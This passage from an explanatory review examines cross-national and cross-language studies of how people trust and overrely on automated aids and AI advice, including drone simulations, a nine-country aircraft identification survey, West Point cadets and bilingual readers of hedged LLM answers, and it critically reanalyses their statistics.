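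The gap in checking between countries depended on the border colour and the version of the aid. It was widest for yellow cues, which signalled uncertainty. Turkish students checked 42% of these pictures, Americans 50% and Taiwanese 52%. With the more reliable aid, in which every colour was right 80% of the time, the overall checking rates were 41% in Turkey, 47% in the United States and 55% in Taiwan. With the less reliable aid they were 43%, 50% and 47%, and the countries did not differ significantly. The finding that the least trusting group checked least is therefore well supported only for the more reliable aid.

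On average, students checked the worse aid about as often as the better one, and the Taiwanese checked the better one more often. Students checked red cues most and green ones least, although the two were equally reliable. Chien and colleagues suggest that a box prompted people to check whether it marked a real target, while people who saw a green border checked only if something in the picture caught their eye.

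### Equal agreement, unequal errors

Students in the three countries did not differ significantly in the share of red and yellow cues they followed (p = 0.371). But Turkish students followed fewer of the correct alarms than American or Taiwanese students did. They also rejected fewer of the false alarms than the Americans did, and did not differ significantly from the Taiwanese on this measure.

In signal detection terms, the Turkish students had a lower $d'$, meaning they were worse at telling right alarms from wrong ones, and about the same criterion, meaning they were about as ready as the others to go along with an alarm. This result fits poorly with the idea that attitudes drive reliance, because a general attitude should affect the criterion more than $d'$.

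The results for green cues were slightly different. Compared with the Americans, the Turkish students followed the aid a little less often overall, agreed with fewer of its correct all-clears, and caught fewer of the targets it had missed.

All these national differences were small. Chien and colleagues report effect sizes as $\eta^2$, here the share of variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors in the analysis are set aside. Nationality's largest effect on following or rejecting cues was 0.046, for correct alarms. The aid's reliability had a much larger effect, 0.77, on how often students followed its alarms.

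Part of that 0.77 comes from the measure itself, because people who don't change their habits still follow more of a system's outputs when more of those outputs are right. If red and yellow cues were equally common, 80% of them were right in one condition and 50% in the other. Even so, reliability mattered far more than nationality for how often people followed the aid.

The effect on students' rated trust in the target finder, however, was about 0.03 for reliability and between 0.02 and 0.05 for country, calculated in the same way from the published statistics. Doubling the target finder's error rate, from 20% to 40%, therefore changed the trust ratings about as much as nationality did. A manager comparing such ratings from offices in two countries could easily mistake a difference between the respondents for a difference between the systems.

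### The first failure

Just after the aid first made an error, the Turkish students wrongly followed it in 45% of decisions, compared with 33% in the United States and 34% in Taiwan. This is the experiment's most direct evidence of overreliance. Chien and colleagues had predicted that the Turkish students might abandon the aid at this point, but they followed it 62% of the time, a rate between those of the Americans and the Taiwanese.

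These percentages are shares of all decisions, whereas $F_w$, the measure of overreliance, is a share of wrong outputs only. The published figures allow a rough conversion. American students followed the aid in 56% of these decisions, wrongly in 33% and correctly in 23%. Since 53% of their decisions were correct, they rejected a wrong cue in the remaining 30%. They therefore accepted 33 of every 63 wrong cues, or about 52%. The same calculation gives about 59% for the Taiwanese students and 67% for the Turkish students, so the Turkish group still has the highest rate.

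The conversion also implies that the aid was wrong in roughly 60% to 70% of these decisions, although the researchers had set its error rate at 20% or 40%. Students' accuracy was also far below their average for the whole experiment. The count may include the failed trial itself, which would raise the share of wrong cues. Whether or not that is the reason, these figures don't show how often students normally accepted errors. The false-alarm results from the full sessions are more reliable, and they distinguish the Turkish students from the Americans but not from the Taiwanese.

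### Skill and experience

The Turkish students may have been less practised at this kind of task. They reported using a computer for about 18 hours a week, compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. A quarter of the students did the navigation job without any automated help. Among them, the Turkish students let their drones fly dangerously close to one another for longer, with an average damage score of 22, against 16 in both other countries. The difference was borderline significant. Attitudes to the navigation aid can't explain it, because these students worked without one.

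Lack of practice could also account for some of the missing checks, since a student struggling to keep five drones apart has less time for a three-second delay. And the missing checks can't account for the whole accuracy gap between the Turkish and American students. Suppose that students who don't check are right half the time and that a check always reveals the truth. Six more checks per 100 pictures, enough to match the Americans, would then give the Turkish students three more correct decisions, but the Americans made six more. The Taiwanese made nine more checks per 100 than the Turkish students and four more correct decisions, so checking could explain that whole difference.

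With the better aid, Turkish students decided correctly 78% of the time, slightly less than the 80% they would have achieved by obeying every cue. American students reached 84%. The Turkish students would have done better by following more of the aid's correct cues. Their accuracy rose from 74% in the slow sessions to 78% in the fast ones, and the Taiwanese students improved similarly. Chien and colleagues think this may be because students followed more alarms when they were busy.

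Academic background is another possible explanation. The 2020 paper describes the Americans as students of information science and the other two groups as students of business. The project's public data archive, *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2017), instead lists students from an information science school in Pittsburgh, a computer science department in Taipei and a psychology department at Özyeğin. On either account, the groups differed in training as well as nationality. The 2020 paper states that the comparisons use "intact groups" and "cannot exclude differences between college populations" unrelated to national culture, including computer skills and experience with automated systems.

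Students at one university also don't represent a whole country, and three countries are too few to establish a correlation. Across the three countries' averages, general trust correlates at −0.91 with wrongly following the aid after its first failure, but with three points a correlation must be stronger than 0.99 to be statistically significant.

### Were the sessions counted as separate people?

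The published statistics suggest a problem with the analysis. Most of the tests have 672 error degrees of freedom, a number that indicates how many independent observations a test assumes. The experiment had 3 countries, 2 levels of reliability, 4 kinds of navigation aid and 2 speeds, which makes 48 combinations. With 360 people and two sessions each, there were 720 sessions, and

$$720 - 48 = 672$$

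This match suggests that the researchers analysed the two sessions as if they came from different people. A comparison of countries should count each person once, which would leave 336 degrees of freedom (360 people minus 24 combinations of country, reliability and navigation aid). This is an inference from the numbers, and the 2018 paper describes the method as a mixed-model analysis, which would normally account for repeated sessions.

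If the inference is right, the differences between countries look more certain than they are. A student who checks often in one session probably does so in the next, so the second session adds less information than a new student would. When a person's two sessions correlate at $r$, the test statistic $F$ for a difference between countries is too large by a factor of about $1 + r$. With $r = 0.5$, the p-value for the gap in checking between American and Turkish students would rise from 0.018 to about 0.07, which is not significant. The gap in checking between Taiwanese and Turkish students would still be significant. American and Turkish students would also still differ significantly in wrongly following the aid after its first failure, although the p-value would rise from 0.003 to about 0.02.

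### Trust and errors among individual students

The dissertation reports that, across all sessions, students' trust in the target finder correlated 0.14 with following it, 0.16 with relying on it appropriately and −0.14 with following it wrongly. More trusting students thus made slightly fewer overreliance errors, which matches the direction of the difference between countries. The correlation with overreliance was also negative within each country, but significant only in Taiwan (−0.19).

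Trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in overreliance, and even that may result from the design of the experiment. Students with the more reliable aid trusted it more, and they also saw fewer wrong cues to follow. Pooling the two conditions would therefore produce a negative correlation even if trust had no effect on anyone's judgement. Students also rated their trust after each session, when they already knew how well they had done with the aid. A cleaner test would use the general trust scores, which students gave beforehand, and compare students who used the same version of the aid.

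### The same students and a route planner

The 2020 paper covers the navigation job. A quarter of the students in each country had no aid. Another quarter saw highlights where drones were about to collide or enter a danger zone, and had to reroute them by hand. Another group could press a button to accept a new route from an automatic planner, without seeing the route or the reason for it. The last group had both the highlights and the planner. The system that detected conflicts was right 90% of the time, and the planner's routes always avoided the conflict.

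With the unexplained planner, Turkish students accepted only 22% of the proposed routes. The Taiwanese accepted significantly more than either the Turkish or the American students. Accepting every proposal would have prevented all damage from drones flying too close together, but caused a few needless detours. Students who declined a proposal could still reroute the drones by hand, but the Turkish students still had the highest damage score, at 21, compared with 14 for the Americans and 12 for the Taiwanese.

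Low trust was therefore associated with different mistakes in the two jobs. The Turkish students accepted more of the target finder's false alarms than the Americans did, but they turned down help from the planner that was nearly always good. Someone who knew only their general trust score could have guessed the second result but would probably have got the first wrong.

Chien and colleagues interpreted the Taiwanese students' willingness to accept unexplained routes as *automation bias*, consistent with their prediction that people in a face culture defer to authority. But the advice was right nine times in ten, and accepting it led to fewer near-collisions. The experiment had no condition in which the planner was often wrong, so it can't show whether the students would have followed bad routes just as willingly.

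The correlation between trust in the aid and accepting the unexplained routes was 0.30 overall, 0.44 among Turkish students, 0.27 among Americans and 0.17 among Taiwanese. The researchers conclude that trust had no effect in Taiwan, but each country's figure comes from only 30 people with two sessions each, and the differences between countries could be due to chance. When students could also see the conflict that a route would avoid, the overall correlation fell to 0.09. The researchers attribute this to people relying on trust when they can't see what the automation is responding to.

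Seeing the conflict also changed behaviour. American and Turkish students accepted an average of 13 routes per session with the highlights, compared with 5 without them, while Taiwanese students accepted 15, compared with 11. With the highlights, the countries no longer differed significantly in how often students accepted routes or in damage from near-collisions, which was 9 for the Americans and Taiwanese and 10 for the Turkish students. Chien and colleagues recommend extra transparency when introducing automation in honour cultures, and add that it might be unwise to offer driverless cars without a steering wheel there. A simulator experiment with 120 students is weak evidence for the advice about steering wheels. It gives stronger support for showing people the conflict, because the researchers assigned students to the displays at random and the highlights helped the Americans too.

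## The nine-country aircraft identification experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave about 9,000 adults a simpler task than the one in the drone experiment, which compared students at one university in each of three countries. The participants included about 1,000 people from each of Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented adults in cities.

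Horowitz and Kahn gave participants some wrong recommendations and asked them what they thought of AI. They therefore collected nearly all the data needed to test whether national attitudes predict national rates of overreliance. But in their 2023 preprint, they analyzed individuals and deliberately set national differences aside in their statistical models.

### Friend or enemy

Participants compared an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback, and then completed ten test rounds. In the five easier test rounds, they had 10 seconds and could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the five harder ones, they had 7 seconds, and the picture completely hid one of the three features they needed.

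After most first answers, participants saw a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the high-confidence version, the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". In the low-confidence version, it was still being tested and trained. The researchers randomly assigned the type of adviser, the high- or low-confidence wording, and whether the recommendation was correct, which made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants got no recommendation and could not change their answer.

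Because the eight combinations were about equally common, the advice was right only about half the time, no matter how well tested the adviser was said to be. With two possible answers, that is no better than guessing, but participants had no way of knowing this.

Participants did barely better than chance on their own. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Most people were therefore choosing between a judgement of their own that was close to a guess and a random recommendation, so the experiment is a reasonable measure of willingness to defer but a poor measure of how well people catch errors in work they understand.

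### What the 23% switching rate measures

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted about half of all first answers, regardless of their accuracy. If every change was toward the advice, participants followed about 46% of the recommendations that contradicted their first answer.

That is still not a rate of overreliance, because it combines correct and incorrect advice. In the preprint's appendix, Horowitz and Kahn separate the two for participants who did poorly in the practice rounds. When these participants switched to an AI's recommendation, the switch corrected a mistake about 50% of the time among those with the least AI background, rising to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that people who know AI better may judge more accurately when to accept its advice, although few participants had the highest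 level of AI background.

The other influences on switching were small. After AI advice, people switched 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was supposedly well tested, and 3.5 points more often in the harder rounds. Each additional correct practice round lowered switching by about 1 point.

The adviser's identity also made little difference. One regression estimates that AI advice raised switching by 4.5 points, but its comparison group includes the control rounds, in which nobody could switch. The same calculation would give 4.6 points if people had switched 23% of the time for both AI and human advisers. The effect of the adviser's identity did depend slightly on training. People switched most often for the well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. If people treat an AI's advice much like a colleague's,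 their opinion of AI can have little influence on how much they rely on it.

### The curve with AI background

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.23. Familiarity with AI and experience of using it each counted for two-fifths of the score, and two quiz questions counted for the remaining fifth. Only 25 of 9,016 people got full marks on the quiz.

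They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would avoid it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They call this a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. In their model, the probability of switching answers after AI advice is about 20% at the lowest background score, peaks at 25% in between, and falls to 16% at the highest score.

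The fall to 16% is less secure than the rise. The fitted curve adds $1.289x - 1.547x^2$ to the log-odds of switching, where $x$ is the background score, so it peaks at

$$x = \frac{1.289}{2 \times 1.547} \approx 0.42$$

About three-quarters of the participants scored below 0.31, where the curve is still rising. The curve falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody had. At 0.86, the highest score in the data, it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The unadjusted averages peak at a much lower score, around 0.2, so the position of the peak is also uncertain.

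The experiment didn't test the Dunning–Kruger explanation, which would require comparing what people thought they knew with what they did know. Overconfidence can also make people follow AI too rarely instead of too often, if they overestimate their own eyesight rather than the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

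If the curve is right, more exposure to AI could make a country's people either more or less willing to switch. People would switch about 22% of the time in a country where everyone scored 0.1 or one where everyone scored 0.73, compared with 25% in a country where everyone scored 0.4. The spread of scores also matters. If half of a country's people scored 0 and half scored 0.8, their average exposure would still be 0.4, but they would switch about 20% of the time.

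Exposure differs a lot between countries. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* reports that in the 25-country Pew survey, roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14% and 12% in two other countries. But the whole curve spans less than 10 percentage points, so differences in exposure alone would produce only modest national differences in switching. The curve also comes from comparing people within countries, so it may not describe differences between countries, or apply to other uses of AI. In *Adopting AI* (2023), people who knew more about AI were less supportive of autonomous weapons, but no more or less supportive of autonomous surgery.

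### Do people with warmer attitudes switch more?

The experiment's "trust in AI" score comes from seven statements that people rated from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Four are favourable to AI:

- I am interested in using artificially intelligent systems in my daily life.
- Artificial intelligence is exciting.
- Artificial intelligence is, on balance, more accurate than humans.
- There are many beneficial applications of artificial intelligence.

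The other three statements are that organisations use AI unethically, that AI is sinister, and that AI is dangerous. Most of the statements measure a general attitude toward AI. The one about accuracy comes closest to measuring trust, and 46% of participants agreed with it. About 18% of participants have no trust score, probably because they answered "don't know" to at least one statement.

Horowitz and Kahn write that people with more positive attitudes were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation. They base this on a graph of how often people at each level of trust switched their answers on average, in which the least trusting people switched least. People with above-average trust also responded more to the claim that the AI had been tested extensively.

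The preprint's regressions seem to conflict with the text. The coefficient on "Normalized AI Sentiment" is negative in all four models of switching after AI advice, ranging from −0.20 to −0.35, but it is significant at the 5% level in only one. If higher values mean warmer attitudes, people who liked AI more switched slightly less, after controlling for their AI background, country and other characteristics. The regressions would agree with the text if higher values mean more negative attitudes, but the preprint doesn't define the variable or explain its coding. The published abstract lists "overall AI trust" among the factors that had an effect, but doesn't give the direction.

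Both the graph and a negative coefficient could be correct even if higher values mean warmer attitudes. The graph pools all nine countries, while the regressions compare people within each country. The two results would differ in this way if people in more trusting countries switched more, but the more trusting people within each country switched less, as the individual and country-level correlations did in the earlier invented example.

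The relationship is weak, whether it is positive or negative. If the variable is the trust score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people who score one standard deviation higher would differ in how often they switch by at most 1 percentage point. The preprint therefore can't support a claim that warm attitudes substantially increase reliance, and it provides even less evidence about overreliance.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a clearer relationship in a different task, in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas emissions data from company reports. People favourable to automation accepted more incorrect suggestions, while sceptics caught errors more reliably. The paper identifies attitudes toward AI as the strongest predictor of performance. The results may differ partly because sceptics could look for the right number in the report, whereas sceptics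 in the aircraft experiment often could only guess.

### The missing country results

The regressions use *country fixed effects*, which give each country its own baseline. In simplified form, for person $i$ in country $j$,

$$\text{log-odds of switching}_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta x_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the person's attitude or AI background. The baseline $\alpha_j$ absorbs everything that people in a country share, including culture, language and any difference in how the polling company recruited them. This is a sensible way to estimate $\beta$, the relationship among individuals. But whether Chinese participants switch more than Swedish ones is a question about the $\alpha_j$, and the preprint doesn't report them. It also gives no switching rates or trust scores by country, and no link to the data.

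*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) estimates separately by region how labelling advice as AI affects whether people respond to it at all. The coefficients are 0.16 for the US, −0.25 for the UK and 0.39 for Asia, so an average across the regions would have hidden the negative estimate for the UK.

A reanalysis of the aircraft data would start with the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted a person's first answer. For each country, it would calculate how often people gave in when the advice was wrong and how often they gave in when it was right, and from these the country's $d'$ and criterion. It would then split each person's attitude score into the national average $\bar{x}_j$ and the person's distance from it:

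$$\text{log-odds of giving in to wrong advice}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j) + \beta_B\bar{x}_j + u_j$$

Here $\beta_W$ is the relationship within countries, $\beta_B$ is the relationship between them, and $u_j$ is whatever else distinguishes country $j$. The researchers would also need to check that the seven statements work the same way in every language.

Each country should have about 590 rounds in which wrong AI advice contradicted a correct first answer, enough to estimate how often participants gave in to the AI to within 4 or 5 percentage points. The between-country result would be much less certain, because with nine countries a correlation must exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, the study would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

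### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm aversion* originally referred to people's tendency to discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), summarising a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, reports that people do this even when the algorithm outperforms humans. Researchers now also use the term for choosing one's own or another person's judgement over an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is better. The opposite is *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow the same advice more readily when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that the same people may show either tendency depending on the situation, and that aversion is often stronger among experts.

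Someone who rejects all advice, from people and algorithms alike, underrelies on algorithms but is not particularly averse to them. Detecting aversion therefore requires a comparison with human advice of the same quality, which the aircraft experiment provides.

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They defined automation bias as switching to an AI's wrong recommendation and algorithm aversion as rejecting a correct one. They counted both only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

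| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct (%) | 52 | 77 |
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Automation bias (%) | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| Algorithm aversion, as reported (%) | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Predicted automation bias when AI advice was wrong (%) | 18.2 | 8.3 |

The cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public, yet their trust scores were slightly higher. The two groups' attitudes differed in ways that partly cancel out in the overall score. Cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more likely to call it dangerous. On whether AI is more accurate than humans, the public agreed by a margin of 27 points, while the cadets disagreed by a margin of 7. Responses to that statement would have correctly predicted which group accepted more errors, while the full score would not. Among individuals, the trust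 score didn't significantly predict accepting wrong advice. Someone one standard deviation more favourable to AI was about 1 percentage point more likely to accept it, with a plausible range from 2 points less likely to 4 points more likely.

The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was correct. The predicted rates of 18.2% and 8.3% are closer to a measure of overreliance because they cover only wrong advice. They still include rounds where a person's first answer was wrong and so matched the advice. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, wrong advice led the public to change about 35% of their correct first answers and the cadets to change about 11% of theirs.

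The aversion figures have a more serious problem. Cadets received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the easier rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. But if cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, correct advice would have contradicted them in only about 60 rounds. In most of the 229 cases, then, the advice must have agreed with the cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. The public's 718 cases, out of roughly 796 rounds, have the same problem. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusions that aversion was more common than automation bias and that the two groups were equally averse.

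Subtracting those cases from the rounds with correct advice suggests that both groups switched to correct advice about 10% of the time. Cadets had fewer mistakes to fix, so they probably switched more often when correct advice contradicted them. If so, they were better at telling good advice from bad, and not just more stubborn. This estimate is rough because it assumes that exactly half the advice was correct.

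Neither group was averse to algorithms in particular. The public switched in 12.1% of rounds with an AI adviser and 11.1% with a human one, and the cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, without explaining the difference, but the cadets switch less in both.)

### Training, selection or the later date

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and working with AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time against 4.6%). The researchers see this as a sign of good calibration. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had been told, but in this experiment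 the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others.

Once the model separated cadets from the public, people with more AI background did not accept fewer errors, which suggests that knowledge of AI isn't what protected the cadets. The earlier curve doesn't clearly predict the cadets' advantage either. Their average background score of 0.41 is almost exactly where the fitted curve peaks, so they should have been among the most willing to switch, though the comparison is loose because Kahn and colleagues changed how they calculate the score. Training could still have helped in ways the score doesn't measure, such as by teaching cadets to check identifications carefully.

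Selection is at least as plausible an explanation. West Point chooses its students, and only 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. They outperformed the public by 25 percentage points in the practice rounds, before receiving any advice. A person who can identify the aircraft has less reason to defer to a wrong recommendation, whatever they think of AI. The public's near-chance score suggests that many people misunderstood the task or didn't try hard.

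Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but scores from five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Skill also affects the outcome they measured in two opposing ways. More skilled people get more first answers right, which gives wrong advice more correct answers to change, but they are also better able to resist that advice. An adjustment that doesn't separate these effects can miss much of the influence of skill.

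The timing matters because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. They also accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher background scores. But time alone doesn't seem to have made people cautious. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know". They gave more wrong answers with greater confidence, even though the advice was usually wrong.

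The two groups also differed in nationality, since the cadets attended an American academy and the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues could compare the cadets with just the young Americans in the public sample, but if each country contributed equally, there would be about 78 of them, and together they would have seen wrong AI advice in fewer than 90 of the easier rounds.

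Other soldiers may also be reluctant to follow AI, whether or not they trained at West Point. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage. Their decisions involved much more than identifying aircraft, so they may have been reluctant more because people could die than because of any military habit.

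*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (Defense One, 2026) goes beyond the evidence in its headline, since Kahn and colleagues didn't train anyone. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". To test whether training works, researchers could randomly assign new cadets to take an AI course either before or after the aircraft test. Both groups would have passed the same admissions process and taken the test in the same year.

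## Bilingual speakers and the wording of AI answers

Experiments that compare countries can't easily separate attitudes to AI from schooling or skill. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) avoided much of this problem by testing the same bilingual people in English and in French, German or Japanese. A person's general attitude toward AI is unlikely to change halfway through a session, so if their reliance changes when the language does, the reason probably has something to do with the language.

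### Trivia questions with half an answer

The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of the three languages. All rated their own proficiency as advanced or better. The researchers used the 60 hardest geography questions on a trivia website, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, so that few people would know the answers. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, with the order of the languages chosen at random.

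Under each question, participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "It is most likely". With only this wording to judge by, they chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up themselves later. In each language, five openings expressed strong certainty, 15 moderate certainty and five doubt. Another five were plain, such as "The answer is".

This design holds a person's schooling and personality fixed, but switching languages can change more than the wording of the answer. Someone who speaks Japanese with family and English at work may bring different norms of politeness to each language, or imagine a different kind of speaker behind the answer. They may also miss subtle expressions of doubt in their weaker language. Fluent bilinguals may read Japanese differently from people who speak only Japanese.

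Experience in one language can also affect behaviour in the next. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), people who first used an AI writing assistant in Spanish, which it handled less well, later relied on it less in English. Randomising the order doesn't fully remove such an effect if it is stronger in one direction. This is probably less of a problem with the trivia questions, because participants never saw an answer that could disappoint them.

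### Reliance on confident answers

Participants relied on 66% of strongly worded answers in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese figure comes from 45 people and five phrases, so its margin of error is between 5 and 12 points, depending on how similarly each person treated the phrases.

The English figure averages all three groups, so the 13-point gap between Japanese and English doesn't compare the same people. Rathi and colleagues found that French speakers treated such wording about the same in both languages, which would put their English rate near 55%. The other two groups would then have averaged about 72% in English, and the gap among the Japanese speakers alone could be well under 13 points.

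The comparisons within each group are more informative. German speakers relied less on strong wording in German than in English. In both French and German, people relied somewhat less on plain answers than in English, but their reliance on moderate and doubtful wording did not differ significantly. Japanese speakers relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every strength of wording, including doubt. Japan's reputation for liking robots can't explain this difference, since the same people relied less on the AI in English.

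### Why doubt may count for less in Japanese

Rathi and colleagues say that participants "discounted" expressions of doubt in Japanese, meaning they relied on the answer despite the warning. Their explanation is that Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so a listener learns less from each one.

Suppose speakers are unsure of 30% of their answers. In one language, they hedge 80% of the answers they are unsure of and 20% of the rest, so a listener who hears a hedge can infer a 63% chance that the speaker is unsure. In another language, politeness leads speakers to hedge 90% of unsure answers and 60% of the rest, and the chance is only 39%. Listeners can sensibly discount hedges from speakers of the second language. Doing the same with an AI makes sense only if the AI also hedges out of politeness, and not mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

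Part of the finding may come from how the researchers sorted the phrases. Online raters who reported advanced proficiency in the language judged how certain each phrase sounded, but the researchers chose these raters partly because they agreed with the team's own coding of 15 examples. GPT-4o's most common "doubtful" phrases in Japanese included the equivalents of "I think it's X" and "I think X is correct". In English they included "It could be X" and "It might be X", while the French for "I think it's X" counted as moderate. If the phrases in the experiment differed in the same way, the Japanese ones may have expressed less doubt.

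Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how sure an AI seemed of its answer. The nine Japanese raters heard less certainty in strong wording than speakers of the other six languages did. For the most doubtful phrases, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of English speakers. If the bilingual participants heard the phrases similarly, they relied more on Japanese answers even though the AI did not sound surer to them. But GPT-5 mini wrote the phrases separately in each language, so the strong Japanese phrases may themselves have been milder.

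The Japanese raters also disagreed with one another more. For 25% of the Japanese phrases, their estimates fell into two groups that did not overlap, compared with 14% of the English ones. In 12 of the 20 Japanese cases, one group was a single person. For example, some raters took "I can't assert it, but it may be A" to mean almost no confidence, and others moderate doubt.

### How often the confident answers were wrong

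The trivia experiment can't measure overreliance, because participants saw no answers that could be right or wrong. Rathi and colleagues therefore estimated the risk by combining participants' reliance with results from a separate test of three language models from 2024. The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in five languages, and the researchers prompted them to indicate a level of confidence.

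When GPT-4o expressed confidence or doubt, it used strong wording 42% of the time in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. In Japanese, it expressed doubt 59% of the time. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Of every 1,000 answers that expressed confidence or doubt, about 47 would be both strongly worded and wrong in English, 82 in German and 144 in Mandarin.

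The chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and its reader relies on it is the error rate of such answers multiplied by the rate at which people rely on them. Rathi and colleagues left Mandarin out of the human experiment because the models produced too few phrases expressing doubt in that language.

| | Strong answers relied on (%) | GPT-4o's strong answers that were wrong (%) | Wrong and relied on (%) |
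|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| French | 54.5 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| German | 61.9 | 15.4 | 9.6 |
| Japanese | 78.9 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

People relied on confident answers less in French than in English, but their risk of relying on a wrong answer was still higher because GPT-4o made more errors in French. In Japanese, the risk was 1.57 times the English one. Higher reliance raised it by a factor of 1.19 and more frequent errors by a factor of 1.32, so the model contributed more of the extra risk than the speakers did. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that does not officially support Japanese, the estimated risk was 55% in Japanese and 25% in English.

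These are forecasts, and they assume that people would treat exam answers as they treated trivia. The error rates also leave out answers in which the model did not follow the instruction to express confidence. GPT-4o followed it 29% of the time in English and 89% in French, so the two error rates may cover different kinds of questions. But in a separate test on all the questions, GPT-4o was more accurate in English (81%) than in the other languages (76% to 78%).

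The risk may be higher in everyday use, since models rarely express confidence unless asked, and people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones.

### Equal trust and unequal errors

Two offices can trust an AI equally and respond to its wording in the same way, yet accept different numbers of errors. Let $R_s$ be the share of strongly worded answers that people follow, $R_d$ the share of doubtful ones, and $q$ the share of the system's wrong answers that are strongly worded. If people respond only to the wording, the share of wrong answers they follow is

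$$F_w = qR_s + (1-q)R_d$$

Suppose everyone follows 80% of strongly worded answers and 40% of doubtful ones. The table compares 1,000 answers in each of three invented languages.

| Language | Wrong answers | Strongly worded wrong answers | Wrong answers followed | $F_w$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 52 | 52 |
| B, where the system is less accurate | 200 | 60 | 104 | 52 |
| C, where it is less clear about doubt | 100 | 70 | 68 | 68 |

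Users in B accept twice as many errors as users in A, but their overreliance, measured by $F_w$, is the same. In C, overreliance rises even though the users haven't changed and the system is as accurate as in A. All three groups could get the same score on a survey of trust in AI.

Readers' habits can have almost the same effect as C's unclear wording. If people in A discounted doubt and followed 60% of the doubtful answers, their $F_w$ would be 66%. An organisation that saw only the errors its staff accepted couldn't tell whether to retrain them or change the system's wording. This is one reason to test a system in each language its staff use.

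### Newer models

English has lost much of its advantage in the accuracy of AI answers, at least on school-level questions. *mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 43 languages on 25 questions from the OECD's tests for 15-year-olds. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 scored 96.8% in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, and 100% in German. Claude scored 100% in English, 99.2% in Japanese and 88% in Greek, its worst language. Missing one question every time lowers a score by four points, so the Greek result is equivalent to missing about three questions.

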